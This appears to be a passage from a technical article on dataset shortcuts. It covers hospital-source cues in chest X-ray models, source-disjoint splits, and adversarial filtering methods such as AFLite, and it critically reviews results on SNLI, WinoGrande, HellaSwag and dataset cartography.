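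The best evidence comes from an experiment in which Zech and colleagues changed only how strongly pneumonia was linked to hospital. They drew five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every group 5% of patients had pneumonia, but the share of those cases from each hospital varied. The "hospital alone" column comes from the formula.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | Hospital alone (calculated) | Network, both hospitals | Network, Indiana |
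|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

With equal rates, the network scored about as well in Indiana as at the hospitals it was trained on. The more the rates differed, in either direction, the higher it scored on the internal test and the lower it tended to score in Indiana. A developer who saw only the internal scores would have picked the network in the first row, which had the lowest score in Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of those images showed pneumonia. The confidence intervals for 0.641 and 0.732 overlap, so the harm to outside performance is less certain than the inflation of the internal score.

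### How little of an image identifies its source

The shortcut also requires the model to recognise the source, which turns out to be easy. Zech and colleagues trained another network to identify the hospital, and it was right for 22,050 of 22,062 test images from NIH and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai. It used the small metal markers that technicians place beside the patient to show left and right, but they weren't necessary. When the researchers divided each of 100 NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions per image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

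*When More is Less* (Compton, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) found similar traces in four public X-ray datasets. A network given only an 8-by-8-pixel patch from the centre of an image identified the dataset correctly 73% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, so cropping out the markers wouldn't hide the source. A simple linear classifier could also tell any of the hospitals apart almost perfectly from the internal representations of networks trained only to detect disease, including hospitals that had supplied no training images.

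Collecting all the X-rays at one hospital doesn't necessarily prevent shortcuts either. At Mount Sinai, a network distinguished portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% versus 32.8%). Zech and colleagues noticed the difference in equipment only after reviewing the images by hand.

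### Adding a second hospital

A developer whose model fails at a new hospital might add that hospital's images to the training data. Compton and colleagues tested this on their four datasets with nine labels: seven diseases, a label for having any of those seven, and "no finding". They trained one network on one hospital's images and another on those images plus a second hospital's, then tested both networks on both hospitals. They measured worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest of the four accuracies for positive and negative images at each hospital, so that good results for some groups wouldn't obscure poor results for another.

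Adding data from a second hospital lowered worst-group accuracy in 47 of 108 comparisons (about 43%), even though that hospital was part of the test. The drop was usually larger when the disease was rarer in the added dataset than in the original.

Compton and colleagues tested whether the hospital shortcut was responsible by comparing accuracy on images the shortcut would label correctly with accuracy on those it would get wrong. If disease is more common at hospital A, the shortcut is right about A's sick patients and B's healthy ones. In 37 of the 47 harmful cases, accuracy rose on the images the shortcut gets right and fell on the rest. This is good evidence that the shortcut played a role, though it probably isn't the whole explanation. Adding a hospital with little disease also makes disease rarer in the training data overall, which can lead a network to predict disease less often at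 every hospital.

An obvious remedy is to make the disease equally common in both sets of images, so that $p = q$. Compton and colleagues did this by discarding images, mostly negative ones, from one hospital. Adding the second hospital's images had hurt performance in 47 cases. Balancing improved on the unbalanced mixture in 45 of these, but was better than training on the original hospital alone in only 33. Adding the images had helped in 61 other cases, and balancing made the result worse in 26 of them.

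The lost data explain part of this. Balanced training on two hospitals did worse than training on one in 27% of all comparisons, but in only 16% when the researchers kept the number of training images the same. Compton and colleagues also describe a subtler problem, taken from earlier theoretical work. Balancing makes hospital and disease independent across the whole dataset, but not necessarily among images that look alike. Suppose both pneumonia and hospital A's scanner make the lungs look paler. A pale image is then weaker evidence of pneumonia if it comes from A, so a network can still use the hospital to improve its predictions at these two hospitals. Its knowledge of A's scanner may be useless at a third hospital.

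### COVID-19 images from separate collections

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many researchers built detectors from chest X-rays by combining positive images with an older collection of negative ones. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee reproduced this approach in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (preprint 2020; *Nature Machine Intelligence* 2021). For their first dataset, they took positives from a repository of 408 X-rays gathered from journal figures and websites, and negatives from 112,120 NIH images. For their second, they chose more similar sources. All the images came from the Valencia region of Spain, but the negatives came from one hospital and the positives from several, at a different time.

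DeGrave and colleagues trained DenseNet-121 on each dataset and tested it on both. Its AUROC was above 0.99 on held-out images from the training sources but fell to between 0.70 and 0.76 on the other dataset. Neither choosing sources in the same region nor using simpler networks prevented the drop. Because the journal figures might have shown more severe disease, the researchers repeated the test counting as positive only those Spanish images in which a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, and the drop persisted.

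They then edited images to see which details mattered. When they swapped the left-right markers of a positive and a negative X-ray, the network's estimate that the negative patient had COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to even odds. Replacing random patches of the same size rarely had such a large effect. This was a single pair of images, but moving a patient's shoulders to the top of the picture, where they tended to be in the positive collection, also raised the estimated odds of COVID-19.

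*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection* also warns that an independent test can miss a shortcut. The difference in how patients were positioned existed in both of its datasets, so a network could use it in either. Networks could also recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals, which will help them pass the test if either correlates with COVID-19 there too. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of their models' performance came from signs of the disease. That conclusion goes a little beyond the data, since they did not measure how much of the external score came from these shared cues.

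*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) tested whether sharpness and contrast could separate the positive from the negative images in several COVID-19 datasets. They could in COVIDx, an early open dataset, but not in three datasets that medical professionals had curated. Careful curation may have helped, although the test could not detect other cues.

### What a source-disjoint split can reveal

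In a *source-disjoint split*, no source supplies both training and test examples. Like an annotator-disjoint split, it stops a model from benefiting from the habits of particular contributors. If each test source supplies both labels, the split can show how much accuracy a model loses when it can't recognise an example's source. For example, a model trained by Zech and colleagues scored 0.899 on images from the training hospitals but 0.641 on the Indiana images.

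Splitting by source fails on a dataset such as ISOT, in which Reuters supplies all the real articles. If Reuters is in the training set, the test set contains only fake articles, and a model that always answers "fake" gets a perfect score. If Reuters is in the test set, the model has no real articles to learn from. Verma's split by subject avoids this only by keeping Reuters articles in both sets, so a classifier could still do well on the new subjects by recognising Reuters. The average precision of 0.9475 therefore isn't evidence that the classifier could detect false stories. ISOT also doesn't record who published each fake article, so Verma couldn't hold out particular fake-news sites.

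If each label has several sources, a team could hold out a few of each for testing. Suppose it has articles from ten news agencies and ten fake-news sites, and it trains on eight of each and tests on the rest. A model that had memorised one site's boilerplate would lose accuracy on the test set. But if all the fake-news sites embed videos and none of the agencies do, the word "video" predicts the label as well in the test set as in training. DeGrave and colleagues found a real shared cue of this kind, X-ray positioning, in both of their datasets.

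The way the data is collected therefore has to change. DeGrave and Janizek told Physics World that each institution should contribute both positive and negative cases. For news, Verma suggests using retracted or corrected articles from the same outlet as the real ones. The proportion of positive cases from each source also matters. Mount Sinai and NIH each supplied images with and without pneumonia, but a rule that used only the hospital still reached an AUROC of 0.861.

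## How AFLite removes predictable examples

A team that can't collect its data again can still choose which examples to keep. *Adversarial filtering* removes or replaces examples that a chosen model, called the filtering model, predicts easily. The earliest version replaced the wrong answers in multiple-choice questions. AFLite, introduced in 2019, deletes whole examples, so researchers can also apply it to existing datasets.

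### Replacing wrong answers

*SWAG* (Zellers, Bisk and colleagues, 2018) introduced adversarial filtering to build 113,000 questions about what happens next in a video. Each question gives one caption, such as a woman taking a seat at a piano, and the start of the next, followed by four possible endings. The correct ending usually comes from the real next caption. A language model wrote the wrong endings, because people would probably have left cues like those in SNLI.

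The language model generated 1,023 endings for each caption, and the algorithm kept nine of them as a working set. In every round, it randomly divided the questions 80/20 and trained the filtering model on the larger part to tell real endings from generated ones. In the smaller part, it looked for generated endings that the model scored below the real one. It replaced up to two of these per question with unused endings that the model scored higher.

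The filtering model combined four simple classifiers that used only stylistic features, including length, word choice and the probability a language model assigned to the ending. Over many rounds, its accuracy fell from about 60% to near chance. Crowd workers then checked the questions and excluded generated endings that were gibberish or better than the real one. The best model at the time scored 59.2% on the finished test set, compared with 88% for people and 25% for guessing. Zellers and colleagues warned that subtle artifacts probably remained.

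BERT soon reached 86.7% on SWAG. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), in *HellaSwag*, trained and tested BERT on the endings alone, and it still scored 74.8%. When they also shuffled the words within each ending, it scored 60.4%, more than the best earlier model had scored with the whole question. In SWAG's test set, every correct ending came from a human caption and every wrong one from a language model. A model could therefore answer by recognising which ending a human wrote, much as a classifier can sort ISOT's articles by recognising Reuters.

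Zellers and colleagues reran the filtering with BERT-Large, the bigger version of BERT. With endings from SWAG's language model, BERT-Large's accuracy levelled off at about 75%, far above chance. With endings from GPT, a stronger language model, it fell below 30%. Replacing answers therefore works only if the generator can produce wrong endings that pass for human writing.

HellaSwag, a set of 70,000 questions based on video captions and how-to articles, was built using GPT and BERT-Large. BERT-Large scored 47.3% on it and people scored 95.6%. But newer models can often choose the right ending without seeing the context. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues, 2025) tested models with and without the context and found that about 68% of their predictions stayed the same. The paper's breakdown implies that two models with 32 billion parameters chose the right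 ending about 62% and 65% of the time without any context.

Chizhov and colleagues blame flaws in the dataset. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash to check for grammatical errors and typos, and it found them in 24.1% of the correct endings and 68.6% of the sets of wrong endings. Each set contains three endings, so the gap per ending is smaller. If errors occurred independently, about 32% of individual wrong endings would have one. Length may also help models pick the correct ending. Llama 3.2 1B, a small model, was right 72% of the time when the correct ending was the longest and 59% otherwise.

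### Deleting examples instead

*WINOGRANDE* (Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019) proposed AFLite, or lightweight adversarial filtering. AFLite only deletes examples from a collection, so it needs no generator and adds no machine-written answers for a model to recognise. SWAG's algorithm retrains the filtering model in every round, which takes a lot of computation if that model is as large as BERT. AFLite takes much less because it runs a large model over each example once, saves the embeddings, and then trains only linear classifiers on them.

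Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, set out the objective formally. Let $S$ be a subset of the dataset. Randomly hold out a part $T$ of $S$, always of the same size, and train a simple classifier on the embeddings of the rest. Let $c_i(T)$ be 1 if this classifier labels the held-out example $i$ correctly and 0 if it doesn't. The expected held-out accuracy is

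$$R(S) = \mathbb{E}_T\left[\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{i \in T} c_i(T)\right].$$

The goal is to find the subset with the lowest $R(S)$ that contains at least $n$ examples. Without this minimum size, one could lower the accuracy by deleting nearly all the examples.

Finding the best subset directly is impractical, because the number of possible subsets grows exponentially with the size of the dataset. Even a single $R(S)$ averages over an enormous number of ways to choose $T$. But the accuracy can be broken down by example. Each example has a probability of $|T|/|S|$ of being in the held-out part, so

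$$R(S) = \sum_{i \in S} \frac{|T|}{|S|} \cdot \frac{1}{|T|}\, \mathbb{E}\big[c_i(T) \mid i \in T\big] = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S} p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the classifier is right about example $i$ when $i$ is held out. This is the example's *predictability score*. The expected accuracy is simply the average of these scores, which suggests deleting the examples that score highest. (Le Bras and colleagues include the factor $1/|S|$ in the score itself when they derive it, but their algorithm leaves it out.)

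### The algorithm step by step

1. Fine-tune a large model on a small random part of the data, then discard that part. This is the warm-up. The model has already seen the labels of the discarded examples, so its embeddings might give them away.
2. Run the model over all the remaining examples and save their embeddings.
3. Draw $m$ random partitions of the data. For each one, train a linear classifier on $t$ examples and use it to predict the labels of the others.
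4. Estimate each example's predictability score as the share of its held-out predictions that are correct.
5. Among the examples that score at least $\tau$, delete the $k$ with the highest scores, or all of them if there are fewer than $k$.
6. Repeat from step 3 until a round deletes fewer than $k$ examples or the dataset has shrunk to the minimum size.

Suppose $\tau = 0.75$ and an example has 64 held-out predictions. If 60 are correct, its score is 0.94 and AFLite may delete it, although it deletes examples with higher scores first. If 40 are correct, its score is 0.63 and AFLite keeps it.

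Each example usually gets fewer than $m$ predictions, because a classifier doesn't count towards the scores of the examples it trained on. On WinoGrande, where $m = 64$ and $t = 10{,}000$, each example has about 50 held-out predictions on average at the start, with 47,000 examples. By the end, with about 12,000 left, each has only about 12, so the late scores are less precise than the early ones.

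Repeating the process matters because every deletion changes the scores of the remaining examples. Take the 500 cue items from the earlier two-label example, 400 of them labelled "yes", and suppose the classifiers can use only this cue. They answer "yes" every time, so the "yes" items score 1 and the "no" items score 0. With $k = 100$, three rounds delete 300 "yes" items and leave 100 items with each label. The cue no longer helps, so the scores fall to about a half or lower and the filtering stops. A single round with $k = 400$ would delete every "yes" item, and the cue would then always indicate "no".

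AFLite is an approximation because it removes the examples that currently look most predictable without checking how deleting them will affect the rest. Le Bras and colleagues mention that one could check this by retraining, which would take more computation.

### WinoGrande

Sakaguchi and colleagues developed AFLite to build WinoGrande, a test of common sense in which a model fills a blank with one of two names or objects. For example: "Robert woke up at nine and Samuel at six, so ___ had less time to get ready for school." Changing "less" to "more" changes the answer from Robert to Samuel. Crowd workers wrote pairs of such problems that shared at least 70% of their words. To keep the workers from repeating themselves, the researchers told them to include a word from a randomly assigned how-to article.

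The workers produced 77,000 problems. Three other workers checked each one, and about 53,000 passed. The researchers used 6,000 of these to fine-tune RoBERTa in the warm-up and ran AFLite on the remaining 47,000 with $m = 64$, $t = 10{,}000$, $k = 500$ and $\tau = 0.75$. This left 12,282 problems. Deleting nearly 35,000 problems in batches of 500 takes about 70 rounds. Each round trains 64 linear classifiers, or roughly 4,500 in total, while RoBERTa was fine-tuned only once.

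AFLite deleted a pair of sentences in which a monkey loved playing with balls but ignored some blocks because he found them "exciting" in one version and "dull" in the other. A model can work out what "them" refers to by matching words with similar sentiment, "exciting" with "loved" and "dull" with "ignored". No single word predicts the answer, so filtering on word counts would probably miss the pattern.

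Sakaguchi and colleagues also compared the embeddings of problems with different correct options. AFLite reduced the KL divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, from 2.53 to 0.12 along the main direction of variation. Random deletion reduced it only to 2.51, and filtering by PMI to 2.42. However, AFLite had an advantage in this comparison because it used the same embeddings to decide what to delete.

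Sakaguchi and colleagues released, as extra training data, about 31,700 of the problems that AFLite had deleted, so RoBERTa's accuracy on the filtered test set can be compared across different training sets.

| Training problems | Number | RoBERTa's test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered problems only | 9,248 | About 50% (chance) |
| Sample of filtered and deleted problems | 10,234 | 74.7% |
| All filtered and deleted problems | 40,938 | 79.1% |

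People scored 94.0% on the filtered test. Training on the deleted problems clearly helped RoBERTa solve the ones that AFLite had kept, so it must have learned either something about the task or some shortcuts that still work on the test. Relying only on the words near the blank doesn't work there, since RoBERTa scored 50.0% when it received nothing else.

### What a lower score means

Models usually score much lower after filtering. Le Bras and colleagues applied AFLite to SNLI's training and development sets, using embeddings from RoBERTa after fine-tuning it on 10% of the data. This left about 92,000 training examples. For comparison, they trained the same models on an equally large random subset of the original training data.

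| Model | Full SNLI | Random 92,000 | Filtered 92,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESIM with ELMo embeddings | 88.7% | 86.0% | 51.9% |
| BERT | 91.3% | 87.6% | 57.0% |
| RoBERTa | 92.6% | 88.3% | 62.6% |

The smaller training set accounts for only about 4 of the 30 points that RoBERTa lost. RoBERTa's accuracy also fell from 90.3% to 66.2% on MultiNLI and from 93.7% to 77.7% on QNLI, where the task is to decide whether a sentence answers a question. (The paper's table appears to swap the names of these two datasets, so these figures follow the paper's text.) On ImageNet, the image network EfficientNet-B7 fell from 84.4% to 63.5% accuracy, but it reached 78.8% when trained on a random subset of the same size.

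Le Bras and colleagues take these results as evidence that the original benchmarks overestimate what models can do. But the drop in RoBERTa's score is partly caused by the method itself. AFLite deletes examples because classifiers trained on RoBERTa's embeddings get them right, and RoBERTa will usually get the same examples right. Removing them lowers its score whether it was using shortcuts or doing the task well.

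A rough calculation suggests that selection alone could explain much of RoBERTa's fall to 62.6%. AFLite kept 18.6% of the roughly 495,000 SNLI training examples that remained after the warm-up, and RoBERTa was wrong on 7.4% of the original development set. If filtering also kept 18.6% of the development examples, including all of RoBERTa's mistakes, those mistakes would make up 7.4/18.6, or about 40%, of what remained, and the same model would score about 60%. The real filter can't pick out the mistakes so precisely.

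The random subset controls for the amount of training data but not for the harder questions in the filtered development set. Human accuracy also fell on the filtered data, from 88.1% to 77.8%. Many of the deleted pairs look easy for legitimate reasons. In one, the premise is that a man in a green apron smiles behind a food stand, and the hypothesis is that a man smiles. AFLite kept a pair in which the premise is that people are throwing tomatoes at each other, and the hypothesis is that they are having a food fight.

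The same problem affects a comparison meant to show that repeated filtering works better than a single pass. Le Bras and colleagues used one model to delete the most predictable SNLI examples all at once, leaving a subset as large as AFLite's. RoBERTa scored 72.1% on this subset and 62.6% on AFLite's. This shows that AFLite produces a harder dataset, though not necessarily one with fewer shortcuts. The two methods also use different numbers of classifiers, so the 9.5-point gap doesn't measure the benefit of repetition alone.

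An experiment with artificial data gives clearer evidence, because Le Bras and colleagues added the cue themselves. They arranged points in concentric circles and labelled each point by its circle, so no straight line could separate the two classes. For 75% of the points, they added features that a linear classifier could use to predict the label. They repeated this with four different gaps between the circles.

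Before filtering, a linear classifier scored between 74% and 84%. Afterwards it scored between 51% and 53%, about the same as chance. A support vector machine, which can draw curved boundaries, fell 6 to 13 points, from between 84% and 97% to between 71% and 91%, partly because it had also been using the planted features. AFLite had removed most of the planted cue's benefit and left a task that a suitable model could still do.

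### Testing on data that AFLite never touched

Independent test sets avoid the built-in drop in scores because filtering the training data leaves them unchanged. If a model does better on them after training on filtered data, selecting the training examples must have helped. Le Bras and colleagues made a larger filtered version of SNLI for this purpose, with 182,000 examples, and compared it with the full training set of 550,000.

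One of the tests was HANS, which targets models that answer "entailment" whenever the hypothesis reuses words from the premise. It has three categories, each illustrated here by a premise and a hypothesis that doesn't follow from it. In *lexical overlap*, the premise contains all the words of the hypothesis ("The judge was thanked by the lawyer" and "The judge thanked the lawyer"). In *subsequence*, the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise ("The friend of the judge slept" and "The judge slept"). In *constituent*, the hypothesis is a complete grammatical unit of the premise ("If the judge slept, the lawyer left" and "The judge slept").

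The other two tests in the table are NLI Diagnostics, a handmade set sorted by the kind of reasoning required, and the stress tests by Naik and colleagues. The figures are RoBERTa's average accuracy over five training runs, with the standard deviation.

| Test | Full SNLI (550,000) | Filtered SNLI (182,000) |
|---|---|---|
| HANS, lexical overlap | 88.4 ± 2.2 | 94.1 ± 3.5 |
| HANS, subsequence | 28.2 ± 3.4 | 46.3 ± 6.0 |
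| HANS, constituent | 21.7 ± 7.1 | 38.5 ± 15.2 |
| Diagnostics, world knowledge | 51.8 ± 1.6 | 53.9 ± 1.6 |
| Diagnostics, logic | 57.8 ± 1.7 | 58.7 ± 1.2 |
| Diagnostics, predicate-argument structure | 72.6 ± 1.3 | 69.9 ± 0.9 |
| Diagnostics, word meaning | 65.7 ± 1.9 | 66.5 ± 1.7 |
| Stress tests, competence | 77.9 ± 2.5 | 79.1 ± 1.0 |
| Stress tests, distraction | 73.5 ± 2.9 | 72.0 ± 1.8 |
| Stress tests, noise | 79.8 ± 0.8 | 79.5 ± 0.4 |

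The HANS gains are the paper's best evidence for AFLite. A random subset of 182,000 examples gave only 56.6%, 19.6% and 13.8% on the same three categories, so the gains don't come from having less data. The subsequence gain is about six times its standard error. The constituent gain is less certain, at just over twice its standard error, because the five runs varied so much.

These scores cover only the HANS pairs in which the hypothesis does not follow from the premise. A model could therefore improve just by answering "entailment" less often, without getting better at distinguishing these pairs from entailed ones. Accuracy on the entailed pairs would help rule this out.

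On the other tests, most of the differences are small enough to be variation between runs. Le Bras and colleagues say that the filtered data always matched or beat the full data to within a standard deviation, but accuracy on predicate-argument structure, which concerns who did what to whom, fell by 2.7 points, nearly four times the standard error. The gain in world knowledge may be unrelated to which examples AFLite chose, because the random subset scored even higher, at 56.4%.

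Another test used Adversarial NLI, a dataset collected in three rounds of increasing difficulty. After further training on each round, the model that started with filtered SNLI scored 65.1%, 49.1% and 52.8%, while the model that started with full SNLI scored 58.5%, 48.3% and 50.1%. No repeated runs are reported, so only the first difference, 6.6 points, is large enough to be fairly convincing.

Filtering helped much less with images. ImageNet-A is a collection of unusual photographs that image classifiers tend to get wrong.

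| Training data | EfficientNet-B5 | EfficientNet-B7 |
|---|---|---|
| Full ImageNet | 16.5% | 20.6% |
| Random 40% | 5.9% | 8.5% |
| Filtered 40% | 7.2% | 10.4% |

Both networks did slightly better when trained on the examples AFLite chose than on randomly chosen ones, but they did about twice as well with the full dataset. Le Bras and colleagues point out that RoBERTa had already learned a great deal from unlabelled text, whereas the image networks learned everything from ImageNet. Losing 60% of it therefore harmed them more. Filtering training data removes cues but also loses information, and here the loss clearly outweighed the benefit.

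### Pruning finished benchmarks

Newer benchmarks often have only a test set, because many of the models they evaluate need no task-specific training. Their designers commonly look for questions that models can answer without the input the questions are supposed to require. *ExAct* (2025), a benchmark of expert comments on videos, showed several language models the five answer options without the video. It dropped a question if more than 20% of the models chose the right option.

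This rule is strict. With five models that only guessed, a designer would discard about 26% of the questions even if none had any cues, because at least two models would answer them correctly by chance.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) used a similar check on WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology. It gave three language models only the answer choices, and two of them got about half the questions right, compared with 25% for guessing. The paper then reported results separately for questions with and without such shortcuts.

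These checks measure what a model can already do with part of the input missing, so they can overlook regularities that a model would learn from other questions of the same kind. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, therefore recommend that designers cross-validate on the test set before releasing it. They divide the questions into five parts, fine-tune a language model on the text and answers of four parts, and score it on the fifth. They repeat this until each part has been held out once, so every question gets a score from a model that was not trained on it. As in AFLite, a high score marks a question as predictable, but this model sees only the text, not the image or video.

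| Benchmark | Text only, before training | Text only, after training on the other parts |
|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 |
| VideoMME | 29.2 | 33.4 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 |
| MMMU, multiple choice | 34.2 | 33.6 |

VSI-Bench, which asks about the sizes, numbers and positions of objects in videos, gained the most. Its designers generated most of the questions from templates, and the answer to more than half of the counting questions is "2". Before training, the model scored almost the same on the multiple-choice part of VSI-Bench (25.5) as on MMStar, a benchmark designed to require images. Training then raised its VSI-Bench score by 13.6 points and its MMStar score by 5.4, a difference that would not have shown up if the model had been tested without training.

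Brown and colleagues adapted AFLite's loop to these scores. Their Iterative Bias Pruning removes the highest-scoring questions in batches and rescores the rest after each batch. They tested a video model, LLaVA-Video-7B, with and without the video and measured the difference in accuracy, which they call the vision-blind gap. They also compared each pruned set with random removal of the same number of questions. These controls are better than accuracy alone, since removing a question that is easy with or without the video lowers accuracy in both conditions.

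On the original VSI-Bench, the gap was 12.4 points for a version of the model that Brown and colleagues had fine-tuned on similar questions. Iterative Bias Pruning removed 54% of the questions and widened the gap to between 14.1 and 14.7 points, while random removal left it at about 12.4. Hand-written rules for each type of question did better, widening it to 16.7 points at the same removal rate. The team released the set produced by these rules, not the one produced by the algorithm, as VSI-Bench-Debiased.

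Even these rules removed many questions that the video helped the model answer. Judging from the averages before and after pruning, the model scored about 8.7 points higher with the video than without it on the discarded questions. Brown and colleagues also did not repeat their cross-validation on the pruned set, so the wider gap doesn't show how many patterns a model could still learn from the set's text. On MMMU, where they had found little for a model to learn from the text, pruning had about the same effect as random removal.

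*Judging by the Cover* (2026) likewise found that rules aimed at particular cues worked better than AFLite. It compared the two on pairs of true and false answers from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions. With 476 pairs left, a classifier that used six surface cues separated true answers from false ones with an AUROC of 0.603 after AFLite and 0.528 after the targeted method. The targeted method had selected pairs using the same six cues, so it was bound to do well on this measure. AFLite may have removed other cues that the classifier didn't use.

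## How dataset cartography sorts examples by how a model learns them

AFLite can keep both subtle questions and mislabeled ones, because simple classifiers tend to fail on both. *Dataset Cartography* (Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues, 2020) tries to tell them apart by tracking how a model's prediction for each example changes during training.

### Confidence, variability and correctness

Fine-tuning usually takes several passes through the training set, called epochs. After each epoch $e$, Swayamdipta and colleagues record the probability $p_e(y_i \mid x_i)$ that the model gives to the correct label $y_i$ of example $x_i$. "Correct" here means the label in the dataset, which may itself be a mistake. An example's *confidence* is the mean of this probability over all $E$ epochs, and its *variability* is the standard deviation:

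$$\mu_i = \frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E} p_e(y_i \mid x_i), \qquad \sigma_i = \sqrt{\frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E}\big(p_e(y_i \mid x_i) - \mu_i\big)^2}.$$

*Correctness* is the share of epochs in which the model's most probable label is the correct one:

$$c_i = \frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E} \mathbb{1}\big[\arg\max_y p_e(y \mid x_i) = y_i\big].$$

Here are three invented examples from a task with two labels.

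| Probability of the correct label, epochs 1 to 5 | Confidence | Variability | Correctness | Region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.95, 0.97, 0.98, 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.03 | 5/5 | Easy to learn |
| 0.2, 0.8, 0.3, 0.9, 0.4 | 0.52 | 0.28 | 2/5 | Ambiguous |
| 0.05, 0.04, 0.06, 0.03, 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0/5 | Hard to learn |

A *data map* plots variability on the horizontal axis and confidence on the vertical axis. Swayamdipta and colleagues used RoBERTa-large to map WinoGrande, SNLI, MultiNLI and QNLI. In each map, the points form a curve that bulges to the right, and most of them are in the top left corner, where the easy examples are.

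Part of this shape follows from arithmetic. A probability is never smaller than its square, so $\sigma_i^2 \leq \mu_i(1-\mu_i)$. An example with a confidence of 0.96 therefore can't have a variability above 0.20, and only an example with a confidence of 0.5 can reach the maximum variability of 0.5.

Variability also ignores the order of the epochs. An example with probabilities of 0.1, 0.3, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.95 has a variability of 0.34, higher than that of the fluctuating example in the table, although the model simply learned it late. *WANLI* (2022), which used ambiguous examples as the starting point for a new NLI dataset, suggests that exceptions to a shortcut may look ambiguous because they take more epochs to learn.

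The regions have no fixed borders. In their experiments, Swayamdipta and colleagues rank the examples and select the third of the dataset with the highest confidence (easy), the lowest confidence (hard) or the highest variability (ambiguous). These thirds can overlap. Most SNLI examples have high confidence and low variability, so an example with a confidence of 0.52 and a variability of 0.28 could well be in both the hard and the ambiguous third.

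### Differences from AFLite

Unlike AFLite's classifiers, the model behind a data map trains on every example it scores, and it may eventually memorise an example's label, even a wrong one. *Data filtering methods for training language models* (Shevchenko and Bruches, 2026) lists the resulting inflated confidence as a disadvantage of cartography. But the map needs only one training run.

AFLite and data maps also treat difficult examples differently. AFLite would keep both an example that its classifiers get right half the time and one that they never get right. A data map separates examples that the model sometimes gets right from those it always gets wrong, so researchers can decide what to do with each group. They may also want to keep some of the easy examples, which AFLite would delete first.

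### Training on one region at a time

To find out which examples are most useful, Swayamdipta and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large on different thirds of WinoGrande. They tested each model on WinoGrande's validation set and on the Winograd Schema Challenge (WSC), an older, independent collection of similar problems. The figures are average accuracies over three training runs.

| Training data | WinoGrande validation | WSC |
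|---|---|---|
| All | 79.7% | 86.0% |
| Random third | 73.3% | 85.6% |
| Easiest third | 69.4% | 83.9% |
| Third chosen by AFLite | 76.8% | 86.6% |
| Hardest third | 77.9% | 87.2% |
| Most ambiguous third | 78.7% | 87.6% |

The model trained on the ambiguous third of the examples did better on WSC than the model trained on the full dataset. But WSC has only 424 problems here, so the lead of 1.6 points amounts to about seven problems, and the lead over AFLite to about four. Repeating the training three times doesn't show how much the result depends on which problems are in the test. The table is therefore weak evidence that cartography chooses better training examples than AFLite does.

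The 5.4-point lead over the random third on WinoGrande's own problems may arise partly because a training set full of difficult problems resembles the filtered test more closely than a random sample does. Swayamdipta and colleagues note that AFLite had already filtered the official test problems, which makes this test harder than WSC, whereas they chose their training examples from unfiltered data.

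"Dataset Cartography" makes the same comparison on the other three datasets. NLI Diagnostics is the handmade test from the AFLite experiments, and Adversarial SQuAD adds distracting sentences to SQuAD's passages.

| Trained on | Tested on | All data | Random third | Hardest third | Most ambiguous third |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | SNLI | 92.0% | 91.3% | 91.8% | 92.2% |
| SNLI | NLI Diagnostics | 61.8% | 60.4% | 62.0% | 63.5% |
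| MultiNLI | MultiNLI, matched | 90.2% | 89.8% | 89.5% | 90.1% |
| MultiNLI | NLI Diagnostics | 65.0% | 64.6% | 65.3% | 66.9% |
| QNLI | QNLI | 93.7% | 92.7% | 93.3% | 93.8% |
| QNLI | Adversarial SQuAD | 81.7% | 78.3% | 83.3% | 83.9% |

On each dataset's own test, models trained on the ambiguous third score within 0.2 points of models trained on the full data. A developer with only a random split would see no reason to prefer either, but the models trained on the ambiguous third do better on all the independent tests. The QNLI result is the most convincing, because Adversarial SQuAD has 5,324 examples and the 2.2-point gain is about 117 more correct answers. The gain on NLI Diagnostics after training on SNLI is only about 19 more correct answers out of 1,105, and the SNLI and MultiNLI rows give the best of three runs instead of the average. Swayamdipta and colleagues say that accuracy rose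 in every category of NLI Diagnostics, but for SNLI it was unchanged at 67.9% on predicate-argument structure.

### When training on ambiguous examples fails

Swayamdipta and colleagues also varied the size of the ambiguous subset of WinoGrande. RoBERTa trained well on the most ambiguous 25% or more of the examples, but with 17% or less it stayed at chance level even after several restarts. It learned something from random subsets of the same sizes, except at 1%, so the small number of examples can't be the whole explanation.

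The 17% subset has about 6,900 problems. When the researchers replaced a tenth of them with easy ones, training succeeded. The model did better on WinoGrande's validation problems than one trained on a random subset of the same size, but no better on WSC. Replacing too many made the results worse again. The researchers conclude that a model needs some easy examples to get started, and leave the best proportion as an open problem.

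An example's place on the map also depends on the model. Swayamdipta and colleagues mapped SNLI with weaker models, including a bag-of-words classifier, and found similar regions with less distinct borders, but the same example can land in different regions under different models. Scores also vary with the random seed used to train the same model. Across five seeds on WinoGrande, the average correlation between runs was at least 0.75 for both confidence and variability. At 0.75, one run's scores explain only about 56% of the variation in another's, which is good enough for choosing thousands of examples but less reliable for judging a single one.

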